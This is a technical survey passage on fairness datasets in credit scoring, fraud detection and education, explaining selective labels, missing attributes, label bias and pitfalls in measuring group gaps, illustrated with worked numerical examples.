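Age is the usable protected attribute in German Credit. Results on sex in this dataset are not usable as evidence about women and men, however carefully the researchers tested their method. For age, researchers usually compare borrowers aged 25 or under with older ones. Of the 190 younger borrowers, 42.1% are bad customers, compared with 27.2% of the 810 older ones. A 30% test set would contain about 57 younger borrowers, about 24 of them bad customers, which is very few for comparing error rates.

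### Repayment is known only for approved applicants

German Credit has selective labels because a bank clerk chose who received a loan, so nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Fabris and colleagues point out that this is a bigger problem for a model meant to replace the clerk than for one used only after a clerk has screened the applicants, because the screened applicants would be similar to the people in the dataset.

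The filter can also differ between groups. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, half low-risk and half higher-risk. In both groups, 5% of the low-risk applicants and 25% of the higher-risk ones would default. A lender approves everyone in group 1 but only the low-risk applicants in group 2. A researcher later uses the lender's file to test a new model that rejects every higher-risk applicant in both groups.

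| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved by the lender, so in the file | 1,000 | 500 |
| True default rate among all applicants | 15% | 15% |
| Default rate in the file | 15% | 5% |
| Defaulters whom the model rejects, all applicants | 83% | 83% |
| Defaulters whom the model rejects, in the file | 83% | 0% |
| Reliable payers whom the model rejects, all applicants | 44% | 44% |
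| Reliable payers whom the model rejects, in the file | 44% | 0% |

The model treats the groups identically, but when tested on the file, it seems to reject 44% of the reliable payers in group 1 and none in group 2. The researcher would conclude that the model is biased against group 1, when the lender had been stricter with group 2. Group 2 also looks three times safer than group 1 in the file, although their true default rates are equal. Collecting more records from the same lender would not help, because the higher-risk applicants from group 2 would still be missing.

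Reject inference methods try to fill this gap by estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid. One approach trains a model on the approved applicants, uses it to predict outcomes for the rejected ones, and trains a new model on both groups. Another gives extra weight to approved applicants who resemble rejected ones. For example, if the lender approved half of the applicants with certain features, each approved applicant in that group counts twice.

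Both approaches assume that approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded features would repay at the same rate. In the example, the weighting approach fails because the lender approved no higher-risk applicants from group 2, so there is nobody to weight. The prediction approach has to use data from group 1, and would assume that 25% of the 500 missing applicants would default, which gives 125 defaults and the correct overall rate of 15%.

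That answer is correct only because of what the example assumes. If the lender had turned down the higher-risk applicants in group 2 for a good reason that the file does not record, such as an impending job loss, perhaps 40% of them would have defaulted. The true rate for group 2 would then be 22.5%, and the file would not show the difference. Using group 1's outcomes to estimate group 2's also assumes that the features predict repayment equally well in both groups, which is often what a fairness audit is meant to test.

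A lender can test the assumption by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, but this costs money and leaves some borrowers with debt they cannot repay. Records of how rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders are cheaper, but they cover only people whom another lender approved. Researchers cannot try reject inference on German Credit without outside data, because the file contains no rejected applicants.

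### Mortgage applications under HMDA

The US mortgage data, by contrast, include rejected applicants but not repayment. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires lenders to report mortgage applications to the government, which publishes them. Since 2018 each entry has covered the lender, the applicants' demographic details and income, the property, the loan terms and the outcome. No other dataset in the table covers as many lenders or records race.

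The label is the lender's decision, so a model trained on it learns to imitate lenders. If lenders wrongly refused 50 creditworthy applicants from one group, those applicants are labelled "denied", and a model that also denies them is scored as correct. An equal opportunity difference of zero on this label means that the model approves the same share of the applicants lenders approved in each group, not that equally creditworthy people have the same chance of a loan.

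Auditors use HMDA mainly to compare approval rates, but these comparisons are incomplete because the public file leaves out the applicant's credit score. Lenders report the score to the government, which withholds it to protect privacy. If one group has lower credit scores on average, part of a gap in approvals could reflect the scores, and outside researchers cannot tell how much. Adding the score would not settle the matter, because past discrimination may have affected the score itself. The public file also leaves out the exact application date and property address, and it rounds loan amounts.

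Missing race entries can affect the measured gap in approval rates. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 applications, 480 of 600 White applicants and 140 of 200 Black applicants are approved. The other 200 applicants have no recorded race, and 120 of them are approved. The recorded approval rates are 80% for White applicants and 70% for Black applicants, a gap of 10 points that excludes the 200 applicants with no recorded race.

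If every approved applicant with no recorded race were White and every denied one Black, the approval gap would be 33 points. In the opposite case, Black applicants' approval rate would be 11 points higher than White applicants'. These extremes are unlikely, but researchers who drop the 200 applications assume that people who withhold their race are like those who give it. An audit should at least report the share of missing entries for each lender, because mainly online lenders probably have more of them.

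HMDA entries can also be used to test language models. A tester takes the income, loan amount and property details from a real application, adds an invented credit score, and writes several versions that differ only in the applicant's stated race. The tester then asks the model whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. This is the same design as the medical vignettes, but the tester has to choose the credit scores, which may affect the size of any racial gap. A model will probably approve very strong applicants and reject very weak ones regardless of race, so a test that uses only such cases could miss a bias that affects borderline applicants.

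Researchers who need data on both race and repayment sometimes use FICO, a set of credit score summaries that Fabris and colleagues also document. The summaries derive from 301,536 credit scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve analysed for a 2007 report to Congress. They give the distribution of scores for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people, and researchers have used them to study how to set score thresholds that satisfy equal opportunity. The dataset contains no individual records, so researchers cannot use it to train a new model on individual features or to compare women with men.

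### Credit card customers in Taiwan

The Taiwanese data cover people who already had a credit card, so the bank had approved all of them. The features include the credit limit and six months of bills, payments and delays, from April to September 2005. The label records whether the customer defaulted in October. A bank can use a model trained on these data to monitor its customers, for example to help decide whose limit to lower. It cannot use the model to decide whether to issue a card, since new applicants have no such payment history.

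The *Default of Credit Card Clients Dataset* covers 30,000 customers and about 6,600 defaults, so it allows much more precise comparisons than German Credit. Sex has its own column, and 60% of the customers are women. Hugging Face's code list for education has separate codes for graduate school, university, high school and "others", plus two codes that both mean "unknown". Researchers have to decide whether to merge or drop the customers with unknown education, and papers that decide differently are not comparing the same groups.

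The bank set the credit limit, so if it gave women lower limits than equally reliable men, a model could learn from the limit that women are riskier or use it to infer a customer's sex. The limit also includes supplementary credit for the customer's family, so a bill may reflect spending by a spouse or child, although the row records the sex and age of only one person. How often this happens is unknown, but it weakens any claim about how men and women manage credit.

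### Bank Marketing

The Bank Marketing dataset covers a Portuguese bank's telephone campaign to sell term deposits, which are savings accounts that lock money in for a fixed time. The label records whether each customer accepted. The dataset is often grouped with credit data, but it is not about lending. A bank could use a model trained on it to decide whom to call, and a customer the model overlooks would miss a sales call, which is a much smaller harm than being refused a loan.

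The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* page offers four versions of the data. The newer full file has 41,188 records and 20 features. The older one has 17 columns and, as Le Quy and colleagues describe it, 45,211 records. The other two are 10% samples. Papers should state which version they used, especially since how researchers prepare this file can change the fairness results.

The length of the last call reveals much of the outcome a model is meant to predict. Of the customers whose last call took less than two minutes, 1.5% opened a deposit, compared with 48.4% of those who talked for more than ten minutes. The bank knows the length of a call only after making it, so a model that uses this feature will look far better than it could perform in practice. Researchers should remove it before measuring accuracy or fairness.

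The protected attributes in Bank Marketing are also poorly suited to testing fairness. Researchers usually compare customers aged 25 to 60 with everyone else, which puts students and pensioners into one group that makes up only 4.4% of the dataset. Le Quy and colleagues mapped the statistical links between the columns and found that neither age nor marital status influenced the label. A method that reduces an age gap in this dataset may therefore have had little real difference to correct.

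### Consumer loans in Romania

*Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (Moldovan, 2022) introduced the Romanian data as a more realistic alternative to German Credit. The Romanian default rate of 5.7% is closer to what lenders face than German Credit's artificial 30%. The features include income, education, type of loan, length of employment and other products the customer has with the bank, but not race or sex. Moldovan considers sex inappropriate as a protected attribute because laws prohibit lenders from basing decisions on it. But without a record of sex, nobody can check whether the lender treats women worse.

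The study's protected group, borrowers under 25, has only about 880 people, or 4.09% of the total. Their repayment rate is about 20 percentage points lower than that of older borrowers, which implies that roughly a quarter of them defaulted, compared with about 5% of the others. Moldovan kept 15% of the records for testing, so the test set has about 130 young borrowers, around 30 of whom defaulted.

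Moldovan compared 12 methods for reducing bias on the Romanian and German data. The table shows some of these methods. The approval ratio is the approval rate of young applicants divided by that of older ones, and Moldovan treats values from 0.8 to 1.25 as fair. Balanced accuracy is 0.5 for a model that separates good customers from bad ones no better than chance.

| Method | Romania: approval ratio | Romania: balanced accuracy | Germany: approval ratio | Germany: balanced accuracy |
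|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.18 | 0.776 | 0.59 | 0.712 |
| Reweighing (weights on the training records) | 0.82 | 0.764 | 0.76 | 0.704 |
| Reject option classification (changes borderline decisions) | 0.98 | 0.714 | 0.94 | 0.711 |
| Learning fair representations (recodes the features) | 0.85 | 0.578 | 0.80 | 0.553 |
| Disparate impact remover (adjusts the features) | 0.96 | 0.507 | 0.82 | 0.674 |

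Without correction, the model approved young Romanians less than a fifth as often as older ones, a much larger gap than on the German data. Reweighing removed most of this gap with little loss of accuracy, but on the German data it did not bring the result into the fair range, so a researcher using only German Credit would have formed a different opinion of the method.

Three methods, including the last two in the table, passed all five of the study's fairness measures on the Romanian data, but their balanced accuracy was only between 0.507 and 0.578. A model that approves nearly everyone treats the groups almost equally but identifies almost no bad risks. Fairness measures on such data are informative only if the paper also reports balanced accuracy or a similar measure.

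### Measuring gaps when the lender has no protected attribute

Lenders often know even less about their customers than the Romanian bank does, partly because of the legal limits described earlier. Companies also fear bad publicity, according to *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021).

This method lets an auditor compare approval rates without guessing each applicant's group. The auditor estimates only the share of women among approved applicants and among rejected ones. If a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and women make up an estimated 40% of the approved and 50% of the rejected, then 240 women were approved and 200 rejected, an approval rate of about 55%. Among men, 360 were approved and 200 rejected, a rate of about 64%.

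The estimates come from a model trained on a separate set of people whose sex is known, with a correction because the mix of women and men may be different among the applicants. In tests under five kinds of difficulty, such as changes in the population, these methods outperformed two earlier ones that rely on guesses about individuals. Some estimated gaps accurately despite classifying individuals poorly, which is an advantage for privacy. A lender that is not allowed to collect data on sex still has to obtain the separate set of records from somewhere else.

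### The Bank Account Fraud suite

Fraud is much rarer than default, and public fraud data seldom include protected attributes. The curators of a well-known set of about 300,000 European card transactions from 2013 converted features into anonymous combinations, so nobody can tell a customer's age or sex. Another well-known collection, based on mobile payments, has no protected attributes either. *Turning the Tables*, by Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, introduced the Bank Account Fraud suite in 2022 to fill this gap. Most of them worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software.

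The suite imitates real online applications to open an account at a large bank. Fraudsters apply under a stolen or invented identity, use up the credit that comes with the account and disappear. The bank rejects applications that a model flags as fraudulent, so honest applicants who are flagged lose access to a basic service. The bank had screened out very few people beforehand, mainly those who were under 18, lived abroad or were barred by regulations. The selective labels problem is therefore smaller than in loan data, but it remains.

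The researchers could not publish the applications themselves, so they generated artificial ones in several steps.

1. They trained 200 fraud models on the real data, took the most useful features of the five best, and reduced these by hand to 30.
2. They added random noise to every column and grouped ages and incomes into bands, so that later steps never used a real person's exact details.
3. They trained 70 generative adversarial networks on the noisy data. Such a network consists of two models, one that invents records and another that tries to distinguish them from the originals, and each improves in response to the other.
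4. From a chosen network they generated 2.5 million records, then sampled 1 million so that the number of applications and the fraud rate in each month matched the real data. They also removed any record identical to a real one.
5. They checked the result by training models on artificial records and testing them on real ones, and the reverse, and by comparing the relationships between columns.

The monthly fraud rate in the real data was between 0.85% and 1.5%, and higher in the later months. Each artificial file has about 11,000 frauds, so chance affects group comparisons much less than in a small file with the same fraud rate. The researchers train on the first six months and test on the last two, as fraud teams commonly do, because a deployed model always scores applications newer than those it was trained on.

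In this dataset, applicants over 50 have about twice the fraud rate of younger ones, possibly because banks offer them more credit and fraudsters therefore prefer to impersonate them. The age in a fraudulent application belongs to the victim or to an invented person, so the higher rate does not mean that older people commit more fraud.

The suite consists of a base file and five variants, each with a different bias that the researchers added on purpose.

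| File | Share of applicants aged 50 or under / over 50 | Fraud rate, 50 or under / over 50 | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77% / 23% | 0.9% / 1.8% | None beyond the pattern in the real data |
| Variant I | 90% / 10% | 1.1% / 1.1% | Very small older group |
| Variant II | 50% / 50% | 0.4% / 1.9% | Very different fraud rates |
| Variant III | 50% / 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | Fraud is easier to detect in the younger group |
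| Variant IV | 50% / 50% | 0.3% / 1.7% in training, 1.5% / 1.5% in testing | The difference in fraud rates disappears |
| Variant V | 50% / 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | Fraud is easier to detect in the younger group, but only in training |

For Variants III and V, the researchers added two columns of invented numbers whose averages depend on both age group and fraud label. Variant V imitates fraudsters who change their behaviour once a bank learns to recognise it. In both variants, the age groups have equal sizes and fraud rates, so rebalancing group sizes or fraud rates would not remove the bias.

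Jesus and colleagues trained 100 models on each file without fairness correction. They set each model's threshold so that it flagged 5% of honest applicants, then divided the lower of the two age groups' false positive rates by the higher. On the base file, the most accurate models had a ratio of about 0.3, so they were more than three times as likely to reject honest older applicants as honest younger ones. With an overall rate of 5%, that means they rejected roughly 11% of honest older applicants and 3% of honest younger ones.

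Many models were fairer on Variant I, where fraud rates are equal across groups. Unexpectedly, the fairness ratio on Variant II was about the same as on the base file, although the difference in fraud rates was much larger. Models found fewer frauds on Variant IV than on Variant II, and far fewer on Variant V than on Variant III, because patterns learned in the first six months no longer held. The best models on the base file were not always the best on the variants, so a method tested only on the base file may perform poorly when conditions change.

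Since the biases are known, a researcher can see which of them a method handles. The size of a gap in these files is less meaningful, because noise, the generating network and the researchers' choices all contributed to it. Some answers on the original forms were also false, through fraud or by mistake. Jesus and colleagues advise against using models trained on the suite to detect real fraud, since fraud patterns differ between banks and change quickly.

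## Student and school data

Like lenders, schools and universities only learn the outcomes of people they accepted. A law school knows which of its students passed the bar exam, the test that licenses lawyers, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have passed. Labels in school data also depend on a chosen cutoff, such as the pass mark, and moving that cutoff can change the measured gaps between groups.

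The table lists the main datasets. The shares for Law School, OULAD and Student Performance come from counts in the survey by Le Quy and colleagues.

| Dataset | Origin | Years | Records | Usual label and its share | Group shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 163 US law schools | Entrants of 1991 | 20,798 in one common version | Passed the bar exam, 89% | 84% White, 56% men |
| Open University Learning Analytics Dataset (OULAD) | Open University, England | 2013–2014 | 32,593, or 21,562 without withdrawals and missing values | Passed the course, 68% of the 21,562 | 46% women |
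| Student Performance, mathematics | Two secondary schools in Portugal | 2005–2006 | 395 | Final grade of 10 or more, 67% | 53% girls |
| Student Performance, Portuguese | The same two schools | 2005–2006 | 649 | Final grade of 10 or more, 85% | 59% girls |
| Students' Dropout and Academic Success | One polytechnic in Portugal | 2008–2019 | 4,424 | Graduated 50%, dropped out 32%, still enrolled 18% | 65% women, 2.5% international |
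| Education Longitudinal Study (ELS) | About 750 US schools | Tenth-graders of 2002, followed to 2012 | More than 15,000 | Researchers choose their own | Extra Asian students by design |
| High School Longitudinal Study (HSLS) | 944 US schools | Ninth-graders of 2009, followed to 2016 | More than 23,000 | Researchers choose their own | Extra Asian students by design |

### One name for several Law School files

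The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the admission test for American law schools, collected the Law School data to check a claim made by critics of affirmative action in the late 1980s that few minority law graduates ever passed the bar exam. There were no national figures at the time. Wightman (1998), in *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study*, followed the students who entered law school in autumn 1991 through up to five sittings of the exam, though some were lost from the study at every stage.

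| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Entered law school in 1991 | About 40,000 |
| Returned the first questionnaire | 29,234 |
| Agreed to the release of their records | 27,478 |
| Graduated by the end of the study | 24,814 |
| Had a known bar exam result | 23,103 |

Fairness papers use the name Law School for several different files. *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* (Zuo, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) and *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) use one of them to test new tools for reducing bias. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (Kim and Kim, 2025) and *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* (Liu, Deho and colleagues, 2025) use one to compare existing methods.

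| Paper | Rows | What the model predicts | Description of the bar exam column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Quy and colleagues | 20,798 | Bar exam result | Passed at the first try |
| Kim and Kim | 20,798 | First-year law school grades | Not used |
| Liu, Deho and colleagues | 21,792 | Bar exam result | Passed the "first year" bar exam |
| Zuo and colleagues | 22,407 | Undergraduate grades | Eventually passed |
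| Dai and colleagues | About 27,000 | Bar exam result | Passed |

The 27,000 figure matches the number of students who agreed to release their records. Clydesdale (2004), in *A Forked River Runs Through Law School*, gives the size of the same study as 27,478. But more than 4,000 of those students have no bar exam result, so a model that predicts the result must have used fewer rows. Kim and Kim credit a version of the data that Kusner and colleagues prepared for a well-known fairness paper. Liu, Deho and colleagues credit the same version, but the two row counts differ by 994.

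The count of 22,407 rows is also hard to explain, because Zuo and colleagues compare only Black and White students, and Wightman had bar results for 20,653 people in those two groups. The larger number probably counts students of every race, before the researchers removed those who were neither Black nor White.

The size of the racial gap in pass rates depends on whether the label records the first attempt or the eventual result. In the version with 20,798 rows, about 89% of students passed, including 92.1% of White and 72.3% of non-White students, a gap of 20 points. In Wightman's report, 94.8% of examinees eventually passed, including 96.7% of White examinees and 84.7% of examinees of colour, a gap of 12 points. The two samples are not identical, but most of the difference between the gaps probably comes from people who failed once and passed later. A pass rate near 89% in a Law School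 file suggests that the label records the first attempt, and one near 95% suggests the eventual result.

The usual split into White and non-White combines groups with very different pass rates. Eventual pass rates were 91.9% for Asian American examinees and 77.6% for Black examinees, and a model could treat these two groups very differently without changing the non-White average.

One column in the file that Zuo and colleagues used holds a neural network's prediction of whether the student would pass the bar. If that network used race as an input, information about race can reach a new model through this column even after researchers remove the race column. The study's model also uses the actual bar result to predict undergraduate grades, which no school could do in practice because students earn those grades before they enter law school. The task can still show whether a method brings two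 groups' predictions closer together, but the size of the gap is not evidence of how law schools treat anyone.

With 8 in 9 students passing, accuracy is also a poor measure of a model's performance. Dai and colleagues report an accuracy of about 0.90 for most of their bar exam models, with a gap of about 0.05 in predicted pass rates. If 89% of their students passed, a model that predicted a pass for everybody would have an accuracy of 0.89 and no gap. Le Quy and colleagues' logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.907 but identified only 11% of the White students who failed, compared with 53% of the non-White students who failed. A law school that used it to decide who gets extra tutoring would miss most of the White students who needed help. A firm that used it to choose trainees would wrongly reject 9% of the non-White students who passed and fewer than 1% of the White students who passed.

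### Who is missing from Law School

Le Quy and colleagues describe the data as admission records, but the study excludes applicants whom every law school rejected. This matters when training a model to decide who should get a place. Suppose a school admits applicants with low test scores only if they have another strength, such as excellent references. A low score will then predict low grades less strongly among its students than among all applicants, so a model trained on the students would give the score too little weight. The problem may differ between groups, since Wightman found that students of colour had entered with lower test scores and undergraduate grades than White students, partly because many schools had special admission programmes.

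Some bar exam failures are also missing from the data. Fourteen states declined to give the study their bar results. Wightman filled the gaps with information from law schools and published lists of people who had passed, and 967 students have a result only because of those lists. Because the lists named only people who passed, graduates who failed in these states could be missing from the data. Wightman compared the 1,711 graduates who have no result with the others and found no sign of systematic differences, so the effect is probably small. If all of them had failed, the eventual pass rate would be 88% instead of 94.8%.

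### Passes and withdrawals at the Open University

The Open University teaches remotely and sets no entry requirements for most courses, so OULAD has no admission filter like the one in Law School. It still leaves out people without the money, time or internet access to enrol. Each row gives one student's result on one of seven courses (distinction, pass, fail or withdrawal), so a student who took two courses appears twice.

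Researchers usually drop students who withdrew. Le Quy and colleagues removed them along with rows that had missing values, which cut the data from 32,593 rows to 21,562. Only 1,111 rows have a missing value, so at least 9,900 of the removed rows were withdrawals. Of the remaining students, 68% passed. Counting withdrawals as not passing would have put the pass rate slightly under half.

A withdrawal in OULAD shows that a student left before the end of the course, but not whether the student was ill, had run out of money, had found a job or expected to fail. Withdrawals may be the most important cases for a university that wants to support struggling students, and dropping them hides any group that leaves more often instead of failing. A fairness result on OULAD is hard to interpret unless the paper reports how it handled withdrawals.

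Women and men pass at similar rates, about 69% and 67%, and the basic features predict the result poorly. The logistic regression that Le Quy and colleagues trained predicted a pass for every student. Its statistical parity difference and equalized odds gap were therefore both zero, the best possible values, even though it identified none of the students who failed.

Papers also use different parts of OULAD. Kim and Kim listed all 32,593 rows but analysed only a social science course, and Liu, Deho and colleagues took a random sample with 5,550 students. Both papers compared disabled students with others. Disabled students are a small group, about 8% in the knowledge-tracing audit described below.

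### Two Portuguese schools

Student Performance has separate files for mathematics and Portuguese. The mathematics file in the UCI repository has 395 pupils. Kim and Kim report the same number, as do Liu, Deho and colleagues. Le Quy and colleagues' survey gives 395 in its text, but its overview table lists 649 pupils for mathematics as well as Portuguese. The survey's own counts by sex (208 and 187) and by age (284 and 111) add up to 395. The two files have 382 pupils in common, so combining them into 1,044 rows counts those pupils twice.

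The label is usually whether a pupil's final grade is at least 10 out of 20. The grade records the school's judgement of a year's work in one subject, and the data exclude pupils who left school before that year. Boys passed mathematics more often than girls (71% against 64%), but girls passed Portuguese more often than boys (87% against 81%), so results from one file do not carry over to the other.

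The features include the grades from the first two periods of the year. Most of the prediction comes from the second-period grade, which has a correlation above 0.9 with the final grade. With both grades included, Le Quy and colleagues' logistic regression reached 94% accuracy in mathematics. Schools do not have these grades in September, so researchers who present the task as an early warning for struggling pupils should remove them.

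The same model correctly identified 96% of the girls who failed mathematics and 84% of the boys who did. These percentages match test counts of 26 out of 27 girls and 16 out of 19 boys, so identifying two more boys would have nearly closed the gap.

### Graduates, dropouts and students still enrolled

Students' Dropout and Academic Success combines the administrative records of undergraduates at a Portuguese polytechnic. It has 36 features on their background, enrolment and results in each semester. Its label records whether each student had dropped out, graduated or was still enrolled at the end of the normal length of the degree. The final outcome of those still enrolled is unknown, because some will graduate later and others will leave.

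Most fairness measures need a label with two values, so researchers have to decide what to do with the 18% who are still enrolled. This choice changes the base rate considerably.

| Treatment of students still enrolled | Resulting label | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as not having dropped out | Dropped out | 32% |
| Leave them out | Dropped out | 39% |
| Count them as not having graduated | Did not graduate | 50% |

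Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, measured how merging outcomes affects group comparisons. They split the students into four groups by sex and international status, and calculated the largest gap between any two groups in the share of students predicted to have a given outcome. The gap was 0.48 for a model with all three outcomes. For models that separated one outcome from the other two, it was 0.32 for dropping out, 0.24 for being enrolled and 0.45 for graduating. A paper that examined only dropping out would therefore have reported a gap a third smaller. For some measures, merging outcomes made the gap larger. The largest difference in accuracy was 0.24 with three outcomes and 0.40 for the model that separated enrolled students from the rest.

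The comparison shows that merging outcomes matters, but the gaps are unreliable. International men make up 0.68% of the data, or about 30 students. Each of the ten test parts contains about three of them, so a single student can change the group's rate by a third. Comparisons by sex alone use much larger groups.

### US school surveys

The two US surveys in the first table come from the National Center for Education Statistics, the education department's statistical agency. It sampled schools across the country, then pupils within them, and followed the pupils into college and work. The data include race, sex, family income, parents' education, test scores and school records. Unlike the other datasets here, the surveys cover hundreds of schools and keep pupils who never went to college in the sample, so researchers can study who enrols in college as well as who graduates.

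The surveys have no standard fairness task. One researcher may predict whether a pupil drops out of high school and another whether the pupil earns a degree, and their results are not comparable. The agency included extra Asian pupils so that it could describe them accurately, and it supplies weights that restore the proportions of the population. A model trained without the weights learns from a sample in which Asian pupils are overrepresented. Outcomes are missing for pupils who do not answer a later round, and if poorer pupils move house more often, their outcomes will be missing more often.

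The 2002 survey also undercounts early dropouts because it starts in tenth grade. The 2009 survey starts in ninth grade and misses fewer of them.

### What an essay score records

Some schools and testing companies use software to mark essays. To test whether it marks one group more harshly, researchers need essays with human scores and information about the writers. The best-known public collection, from a 2012 Kaggle competition, does not identify the writers' groups, but three later collections do.

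| Collection | Essays | Human score | Information about the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | About 26,000 argumentative essays by US pupils in grades 6 to 12 | 1 to 6 | Sex, race or ethnicity, disability, family poverty, whether they are learning English |
| ELLIPSE | About 6,500 essays by US pupils learning English, grades 8 to 12 | 1 to 5, overall and for six aspects of language | Sex, race or ethnicity, family poverty |
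| TOEFL11 | 12,100 essays from an English test, 1,100 for each of 11 native languages | Low, medium or high | Native language |

A human essay score is the opinion of one or two trained readers on how well the essay met a scoring guide, not a direct measure of what the writer knows. Readers might be distracted by small grammar mistakes and give essays by pupils learning English half a point less than equally well-argued essays by others. Software that copied the readers perfectly would match the human scores in both groups, yet it would take half a point from every pupil learning English. Agreement between two readers does not rule this out, since both may react to the mistakes in the same way.

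Essay topic can also create a gap. Pupils of different ages and from different places wrote on different questions, so a group whose members mostly answered a difficult question may look weaker than it is. Comparing groups within each question avoids this but leaves fewer essays per comparison. None of the collections includes pupils who were absent on test day or had already left school.

### An audit of knowledge tracing

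Tutoring software often uses knowledge tracing, which predicts from a student's past answers whether the next answer will be right. The software can use these predictions to choose which skill the student should practise and when to stop. If the predictions are less accurate for one group, its members may practise the wrong skills.

Earlier audits mostly covered an older statistical method. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (September 2026), Dang, Nguyen and colleagues tested four neural networks, DKT, DKVMN, SAKT and AKT. They trained each network on OULAD and on data from Eedi, a British platform for mathematics questions, both in the ordinary way and with two methods for reducing bias. They used 70% of the students for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, with no student in more than one group.

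The main measure was ABROCA, which tends to exceed zero by chance in small groups. The researchers therefore shuffled the group labels 200 times and checked whether the real value was larger than the shuffled ones. They also corrected for running 44 such tests. The table shows the results for networks trained in the ordinary way.

| | Eedi | OULAD |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 118,971 | 19,822 |
| Answers or marks | 15.9 million answers | 166,875 marks on coursework and exams |
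| What counts as correct | The right answer | A mark of at least 70 |
| Socioeconomic measure | Eligible for free school meals or related funding | Lives in a deprived area |
| ABROCA by socioeconomic status | 0.018–0.023, significant for all four networks | 0.004–0.005, not significant |
| ABROCA by gender | 0.002–0.004, significant only for AKT before correction | 0.015–0.019, significant for three networks after correction |

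On Eedi, every network predicted less accurately for poorer pupils, with an AUC 1.8 to 2.3 points lower than for other pupils. The networks predicted a right answer about 11 points less often for poorer pupils, although the actual gap was 7 points. The gender gap on Eedi was close to zero. The pattern was reversed on OULAD, where predictions were worse for women and there was no clear gap by area deprivation.

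Some of this contrast comes from the socioeconomic measures. Eligibility for free school meals describes a pupil's own family, while the OULAD measure describes a neighbourhood, which may include both richer and poorer people. The OULAD sample is also much smaller, with seven or eight predictions per student in the test data, compared with well over 100 on Eedi.

Results on OULAD also depend on the mark that counts as correct. The university's pass mark is 40, but about 96% of marks reach it, which leaves few failures to compare. Dang and colleagues therefore chose 70, then repeated the audit with 40 and 60. At 40, the gender and deprivation gaps were significant for all four networks before correction, with ABROCA values of 0.032 to 0.039. At 60, the gender gap was not significant for any network.

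AKT was the most accurate network on Eedi, with an AUC of 0.807 against 0.757 to 0.765 for the others, but it also had the largest socioeconomic gap. Unlike the others, it learns how difficult each question is. Removing this part lowered AKT's AUC to 0.766 and its socioeconomic gap (ABROCA) to 0.018, the same gap as for the other networks. This is good evidence that the question-difficulty part caused both the extra accuracy and the extra gap, though the audit did not establish why.

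The gap also varies by topic. Dang and colleagues examined AKT's predictions on 195 mathematics topics and found a statistically significant socioeconomic gap in 39. The highest ABROCA was 0.122, five times the overall value. They treat 39 as an upper limit because the test shuffled individual answers rather than keeping each student's answers together, which overstated the significance of chance differences.

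Neither giving more weight to underrepresented combinations of group and answer nor training the network to hide the student's group reduced bias. ABROCA changed by at most 0.0015 in every case but one. In that case, the second method cut AKT's AUC on OULAD from 0.839 to 0.711. The study did not test separate decision thresholds for each group.

An ABROCA of about 0.02 is small, and the audit did not measure whether the gaps led to worse teaching. The audit also covers only part of Eedi's pupils, since 71% have no recorded socioeconomic status. Test pupils with a recorded status answered 148 to 180 questions each on average, compared with 131 to 134 for pupils grouped by gender, so they seem to be heavier users of the platform. The gap among lighter users could be larger or smaller.

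## When the recorded label is wrong more often for one group

The label in a dataset often records something slightly different from the outcome of interest. The hospital tool that Obermeyer and colleagues examined predicted the cost of care, but the hospital wanted to know who was ill. Chest X-ray labels come from radiologists' reports, and credit files show repayment only for borrowers the bank approved. When these mismatches affect one group more than another, they can hide a real gap between groups or create a false one, as Bernhardt and colleagues argued about chest X-rays. Testing on new people does not solve this, because the same staff, forms or software labelled both the training records and the test records.

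### Two equally ill groups with unequal records

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 300 of whom have an illness. Doctors recorded the illness in 90% of the ill people in group A but only 60% of those in group B, and they never recorded a healthy person as ill. The table compares a perfect model, which flags every ill person and nobody else, with a copying model, which reproduces the records exactly.

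| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 300 | 300 |
| Recorded as ill | 270 | 180 |
| Recorded as healthy | 730 | 820 |
| Ill people recorded as healthy | 30 | 120 |
| Perfect model: false positive rate on the records | 4.1% | 14.6% |
| Perfect model: ill people it really misses | 0% | 0% |
| Copying model: false positive rate on the records | 0% | 0% |
| Copying model: ill people it really misses | 10% | 40% |

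The perfect model seems to raise false alarms more than three times as often in group B as in group A, because 120 of the 820 people recorded as healthy there are ill and the model correctly flags them. It therefore fails equalized odds when measured against the records. The copying model satisfies equalized odds exactly on the same records, but it misses 40% of the ill people in group B and 10% of those in group A.

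Accuracy measured against the records is misleading too. The perfect model disagrees with the records on 150 of the 2,000 people, so its measured accuracy is 92.5%, while the copying model's is 100%. Measured against who is really ill, the perfect model's accuracy is 100% and the copying model's is 92.5%. The perfect model also flags equal shares of the two groups, while the copying model flags 27% of group A and 18% of group B. A researcher who replaced the copying model with the perfect one would therefore report that equal selection rates had lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, when accuracy had really risen by the same amount.

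The same distortion affects ordinary, imperfect models. If b is the true base rate and r is the share of ill people whom the records identify, then

measured FPR = [FPR × (1 − b) + TPR × b × (1 − r)] / (1 − b × r).

A model that detects 80% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both groups would have a measured false positive rate of 12.9% in group A and 20.2% in group B. The formula assumes that the model detects unrecorded cases at the same rate as recorded ones. Unrecorded cases are often milder or less typical, and if the model misses a larger share of them, its measured true positive rate will be too high, especially in group B.

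Statistical parity does not use the label, so wrong labels in the test data cannot distort it. In this example it favours the better model, but only because the same share of each group is ill. If group B really had a smaller share of ill people, the perfect model would select a smaller share of that group and so fail statistical parity.

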